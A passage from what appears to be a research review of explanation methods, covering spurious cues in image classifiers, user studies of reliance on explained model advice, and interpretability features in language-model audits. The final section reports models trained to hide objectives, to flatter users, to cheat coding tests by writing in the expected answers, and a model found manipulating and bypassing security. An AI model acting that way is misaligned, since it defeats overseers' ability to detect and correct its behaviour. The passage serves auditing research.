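The most convincing test in "Spurious Features Everywhere" used real photographs that showed the cue without the object. The paper calls a cue harmful if it is enough on its own to make the classifier name the class. Adding noise to the cue can't establish this, because the object is still in the picture. Four classifiers all labelled some photographs of bird feeders as "hummingbird", though no hummingbird was present. Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The paper's dataset has 75 photographs of a cue without the object for each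 of 100 classes. It includes only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers got wrong, so it shows that the failures exist but not how common they are.

Both groups also tried to make classifiers less dependent on these cues. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core regions during training, and penalised the network for being sensitive to those regions. Accuracy when noise covered everything except the core regions rose by 12 percentage points, with no loss on ordinary images. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided retraining. If $\alpha_l(x)$ is what component $l$ adds to the score $f_k(x)$ for class $k$, they removed the positive contributions of the set $S_k$ of spurious components:

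$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}$$

They measured the effect by how often a classifier gave a class a higher probability for a real photograph of it than for a photograph showing only the cue. For the classifier in which they had found the components, this rose from 63.0% to 76.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The method also worked on other classifiers, but the gains were mostly smaller. One of the most accurate classifiers improved only from 91.9% to 92.5%.

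The researchers also tried the fix on photographs they had collected without using a network to select them. Before the fix, the classifier labelled seven of ten photographs of American flags without a pole as "flagpole". Afterwards it mislabelled none of them this way. For photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, mistakes fell from six in ten to three in ten.

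## Studies of people who judge a model with the help of examples or words

The crowd workers who looked for spurious cues in ImageNet classifiers judged the classifiers' features directly. In most research on how people use AI explanations, participants have a more practical task. They see a model's answer with an explanation and decide whether to accept it.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

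Reliance on a model is called appropriate when people accept its advice if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. To measure this, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ask people for an answer, show them the model's advice and let them change their minds. People who start with a wrong answer should switch when the advice is right, and people who start with the right answer should keep it when the advice is wrong. This gives two rates:

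$$\text{switching rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{keeping rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Researchers usually call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the model has a switching rate of 1 and a keeping rate of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. If an explanation raises one rate and lowers the other by a similar amount, it changes how much people trust the model without helping them tell good advice from bad.

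The initial answer matters because people make mistakes without help. If a study records only final answers, a person who agrees with the model's mistake seems to have been misled, even if they would have made the same mistake alone.

### Birds explained in pictures or sentences

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, come closest to comparing examples with words. They asked 136 people to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with a model's answer and an explanation. They used a short test to divide the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on it, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

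About half of each group saw examples, which were the three training photographs the network treated as most similar to the bird. The others read a computer-written sentence about the bird's appearance, which might mention a yellow belly and a grey head. The model was right about six birds and wrong about the other six, and half the explanations in each set were incorrect.

An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the model had named, even when the model was wrong. Correct sets of examples showed only that species. In an incorrect set, at least two of the three photographs showed other species. An incorrect sentence got some detail of the named species wrong.

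When the model was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if the examples were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if they were correct. Casolin and colleagues later reported that correct examples given with wrong advice had misled Morrison's experts. Morrison states the opposite at one point in the results, but the rates and the sign of the regression coefficient both support Casolin and colleagues. When the explanation was a sentence instead, experts kept the right answer 9 percentage points more often if the sentence was correct, but the difference was not significant.

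When the model was right, non-experts switched to the right answer 26 points more often with correct examples than with incorrect ones. The gap was 16 points for experts, though the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.10). For non-experts who read sentences, the gap was only 3 points.

Morrison and colleagues combine the two effects into one number, the distance

$$\sqrt{(\Delta_{\text{switch}})^2 + (\Delta_{\text{keep}})^2}$$

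where each $\Delta$ is the rate with correct explanations minus the rate with incorrect ones. For examples it was 0.32 among experts and 0.26 among non-experts, and for sentences 0.11 and 0.06. They call this measure deception, but it really measures how strongly people react to whether an explanation fits the advice, and some of that reaction is sensible. A person who sees three unrelated birds beside the model's answer has some reason to doubt the answer.

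People seem to have taken three photographs of the same species as a sign that the model was right, and photographs of different species as a sign that it was unsure. The photographs showed a mixture of species in 90% of the cases where the advice was right but the examples were incorrect.

When the model's advice was wrong, some of the incorrect examples showed the correct species. The model called one Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three example photographs showed Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already said "Tennessee warbler" would naturally keep that answer. Part of the gap between 57% and 29% may therefore come from incorrect examples helping people, rather than from correct ones harming them. Every participant saw some explanation, so the study can't separate the two effects.

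The study also can't show that words are safer, because people can't react to an error they don't notice, and one wrong detail in a sentence is much harder to notice than a photograph of the wrong bird. Morrison and colleagues decline to say which format is better. Experts' accuracy rose from 48% to 57% with sentences and from 46% to 55% with examples, while the model's accuracy was 50%.

The rates at which non-experts kept their correct answers are not very informative. They had identified only 6% to 8% of the birds correctly on their own, so they can have had a correct answer to keep in only about a dozen cases per format. Their final accuracy, which is more informative, was 49% in both formats when the explanations were correct. When the explanations were incorrect, it fell to 43% with sentences and 37% with examples.

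### Examples compared with bare advice

Casolin and colleagues included the missing control group. Their 274 participants identified 12 birds in photographs from the same collection, with a reference picture of each possible species to make up for their lack of expertise. The model was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the model's answer. Another also saw the photograph with the most influential pixels highlighted, a third saw the two most similar training photographs, and a fourth saw those two photographs with highlights.

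| What came with the advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switching rate | Keeping rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Participants with examples followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong. For the two groups with examples combined, the keeping rate was 1 to 25 points lower than with bare advice (95% confidence interval). Their switching rate was clearly higher than with highlights alone, but the evidence that it was higher than with bare advice was weaker. The two effects cancelled out, and accuracy rose by 7.3 points with examples and 7.2 points with no explanation.

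Nearly all of these examples showed the species the model had named, so they correspond to Morrison's correct examples. The drop in the keeping rate suggests that such examples themselves do some harm when the advice is wrong, and that helpful mismatches don't fully explain Morrison's result.

In a second task, the same participants saw new photographs with explanations but without the model's answer, and guessed which species the model had named. When the model was wrong and the examples fitted its answer, people with examples guessed that answer 34 points more often than people with highlights. They were the best at telling what the model had predicted, but also the most likely to accept its mistakes. Casolin and colleagues suggest this happened because people could work out from the examples what the model had predicted without knowing why.

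### Examples that come with the true answer

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, got a much better result from examples. They asked each of 26 people either to judge from a census profile whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars or to judge from an online biography which of five professions someone had. Thinking aloud, each participant answered 16 cases alone and then saw them again with a model's answers, ten of which were right.

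For half the cases, the participant saw feature weights, which show how much each word or detail contributed to the model's answer. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's answer and the true answer for each.

| Task | Person alone | With feature weights | With examples | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
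| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

With examples, people did better than they or the model did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. The sample was small and the analysis exploratory, with p-values of 0.07 for income and 0.04 for profession. Nobody saw the model's answer without an explanation, so some of the gain may have come from the answer itself. But people also saw the model's answer in the feature-weight condition, and they gained little or nothing.

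Chen and colleagues report enough counts to calculate the two reliance rates across both tasks. With feature weights, people switched to correct advice in 25 of 35 cases (71%) but kept a correct answer against wrong advice in only 13 of 31 (42%). With examples, they switched to correct advice in 26 of 42 cases (62%) and kept a correct answer in 24 of 38 (63%). Examples therefore made people less willing to follow the model, the opposite of what Casolin and colleagues found with birds.

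Much of this difference arose because the true answers let participants see whether the model had been right about similar cases. The next table covers the 78 cases with examples in which the model was wrong, and again combines the two tasks.

| The model's answers on the two examples | Cases | Person right before | Person right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| One right, one wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
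| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |

All of the improvement came from cases in which the model had also been wrong about both examples. In the other cases participants gave fewer right answers, much as Morrison's experts did when the photographs looked consistent. In this study the model was wrong about both examples only when its answer to the current case was also wrong, so errors on both were a perfectly reliable warning.

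The participants did more than copy the examples' true answers. Copying the nearest neighbour's answer every time would have scored only 63% on income and 60% on profession. In the recordings, people checked whether the examples were comparable. One participant rejected the model's answer of "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did those of two professors in the examples.

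Feature weights seem to have discouraged this kind of reasoning. Participants said the coloured words led them to scan the highlights instead of reading the biography. Several who had been right on their own deferred to the model because they couldn't judge whether the weights made sense.

### Showing which part of an example matters

The photographs in the bird studies did not show which similarities the model had used. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) describe an ibex that a classifier labelled "parachute" because the background of cloud and blue sky resembled photographs of parachutes. They built classifiers that compare two images by their five best-matching pairs of small patches and draw boxes around those patches for the user.

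In one study, 709 people decided whether to accept a classifier's answers, half of which were wrong. About 60 people tested each method on birds, and another 60 tested it on everyday ImageNet categories. One method was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the 20 most similar training photographs, chooses the most common category among them, and shows the user up to five of those photographs.

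| What users saw with the answer | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| Patch-matched photographs, boxes hidden | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| Patch-matched photographs with boxes | 69.7% | 77.2% |

When judging answers about birds, people rejected 41% of the wrong ones with no explanation but only 33% when shown photographs of the nearest neighbours. The classifier had chosen its answer by counting these neighbours, so the photographs explained its decision faithfully, but they still made its mistakes look convincing. With boxes, people rejected 53% of wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right ones, 86% compared with 90% with no explanation.

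The groups used different classifiers that made different mistakes, so comparisons between most rows are rough. The last two rows are a fairer test because they differ only in the boxes. The boxes raised accuracy on birds by four points, and a second patch-matching method showed a similar gain. On ImageNet, where most people can recognise objects such as a parachute or a hen without help, the boxes made no significant difference, and people did best with no explanation.

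Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Help Me Help the AI*. They interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird-identification app, and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. Users agreed that similar photographs were easy to understand, but many found them uninformative ("This kind of tells you nothing," one said) because they didn't show which features the app had used.

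Fourteen of the 20 people Kim and colleagues interviewed preferred prototypes, which match parts of the user's bird to parts of typical birds. Many also liked lists of named traits with scores, because they could disagree with a single item, such as red feathers on a bird that has none. Others found the traits too general or the numbers confusing. Some thought a prototype could be ambiguous, and one suggested adding a written description. The study used mock-ups and measured opinions, so it doesn't show which explanation would have led to better identifications.

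### Named concepts that people can correct

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, measured what people do with named traits. A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. One part, $g$, detects named concepts $c$ in the input $x$, and the other, $f$, makes its prediction from those concepts alone:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c)$$

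If a user changes the concepts to $\tilde{c}$, for instance by adding "striped chest" when the model missed a bird's stripes, the prediction becomes $f(\tilde{c})$.

In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people decided which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

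| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People scored two to four points higher when they saw concepts along with the model's advice than when they saw the advice alone, but none of these overall differences was significant. When the model was wrong, concepts helped most clearly with emails, where people who could see but not edit the concepts judged 68% of the items correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

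In the bird photographs, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. In the emails, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether a message applies time pressure, the figures were 22% and 9%. Accuracy was higher on bird photographs whose concepts participants edited (88%) than on those they left alone (79%), but editing was not associated with higher accuracy on emails.

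About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly better than with advice alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who edited may simply have been more motivated, but note that the same exclusion made no difference in the email study.

Named concepts helped because people could compare each one with the photograph. But the study had no group that saw examples, so it doesn't show that concepts work better than similar photographs.

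### Why the results conflict

Results also conflict in studies outside this group. Casolin and colleagues cite one study in which examples helped people identify wrong answers from an image classifier, and another, in a clinical setting, in which people accepted advice equally often whether they saw examples or feature weights.

Differences between the tasks explain some of the conflict. People need little help with familiar objects or ordinary emails. Many can't judge an answer about sparrows or warblers, so whatever accompanies it influences them more. Similar photographs are also especially risky with birds, because a wrong answer is usually a species that looks much like the right one. In the biographies, by contrast, a similar case with a known profession was evidence about the answer.

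The content of an explanation matters at least as much as its format. Casolin and colleagues left species names off their examples so that the photographs would contain no more information than the highlights, and Morrison's participants saw no names either. Chen's participants could see the true answers, and some of Nguyen's could see the matching patches. In both studies, this extra information gave people a way to find fault with the model, and they rejected more of its mistakes.

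Expertise affects how much people can lose by following a model. Someone who rarely knows the species gains by following almost any competent model. In Casolin's study, reliance differed between explanation styles only among people who had started out at least as accurate as the model. In Chen's study, 73% of participants had often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts, so they may have been quicker than most people to treat errors on similar cases as a warning.

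The studies also use different baselines. Morrison and colleagues compare correct explanations with incorrect ones, Chen and colleagues compare people who have help with people working alone, and Casolin and colleagues compare explanations with unexplained advice. The same behaviour could therefore look like a benefit in one study and a harm in another.

### Judging a decision and judging a feature

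The participants in these studies judged single decisions about a bird, an email or a person's income, and none of them had to say what a feature encodes. The examples were neighbours of one input, not exemplars of a feature. No one has shown that the effects carry over from one kind of judgement to the other.

The written explanations also differ from feature labels. Morrison's sentences described a bird, and Bogani's concepts had meanings that people fixed in advance by annotating the training data. A feature label is a guess about the meaning of a direction that the network learned on its own. A person can check "striped chest" by looking at the bird, but one passage on which a feature is active isn't enough to check the label "deception".

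Morrison's participants seem to have trusted the model more when the photographs agreed with one another, and an overseer looking at feature exemplars could plausibly do the same. Top-activating exemplars usually resemble one another, even for random directions in BERT, so this overseer would feel reassured by most displays, including those of meaningless features. Colin's participants did describe features, and were sometimes very sure of descriptions that fitted the images poorly, but they had no advice to accept or reject.

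### Exemplars and labels in real audits

People who audit language models read features, usually as one source of evidence among several. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this objective. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check each team's conclusion against the truth, which is impossible in an ordinary audit. But a team can combine several tools, so the number of successes doesn't measure how much any exemplar or label contributed.

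Such games are hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer can't play again. AuditBench replaces the human players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigates 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. It questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model decides whether any guess is correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

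One tool gave the agent sparse autoencoder features. It ran 50 general questions through the model and collected the 50 strongest features at each token. Another language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. This made the output shorter and less noisy, but it could have removed a revealing feature that appeared among unrelated ones.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and features helped little on any type of model. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool, which used an auxiliary model to write many different openings for the target to continue.

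Features did help with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent's success rose from one run in 16 to eight. The tool returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed these up by asking about AI policy. If the tool had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time, but the researchers chose this case from 56 models. Other tools did even better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in words.

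In another case, the agent had a relevant label and failed to use it. The target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. One feature was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to the cheating. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that it is easier to check a hypothesis against evidence than to think of the right one. Exemplars might have made the connection clearer by showing actual problem statements, but the study varied whether the agent had features, not whether it saw them as labels or exemplars. People might also have used the same label better than the AI agent did.

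Researchers also use features to find out what a training dataset rewards. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a case study on a public dataset of answer pairs in which people had chosen one answer and rejected the other. For 1,000 pairs, the researchers listed the features whose average activation differed most between the rejected and chosen answers. They read the labels and marked some features as relevant to alignment and others as probably reflecting only answer length. For selected features, including ones labelled "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", they also displayed the pairs with the largest differences.

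The labels made the list quick to sort, and the examples showed what the differences looked like in real answers. The researchers hypothesized that length was responsible, but neither the labels nor the examples could show whether it was. Comparing answers of equal length would be one way to test this.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats every automatically written feature name as a hypothesis, because names may be too broad or reflect a superficial cue. The researchers check the names against held-out examples and prompts with one thing changed, and by intervening on the feature. An auditor then sees the description alongside activating examples and the results of interventions.

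*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that feature labels were also used to monitor a model during training. An automated system flagged transcripts in which features reached the 99th percentile of activation. It found episodes of manipulation, bypassing security and breaking rules while features related to guilt were active. In one episode, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest".

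That transcript shows what the model proposed to do with the files, whatever the feature means, but the claim about guilt depends on the feature's label. A feature that responds to the vocabulary of wrongdoing would also be active on "dishonest", just as many supposed reasoning features turned out to respond to phrases like "Let's break down". An auditor could test for this by measuring the feature's activation on a dictionary entry for "dishonest" and on a version of the transcript in which the model proposes the same workaround without moral language.
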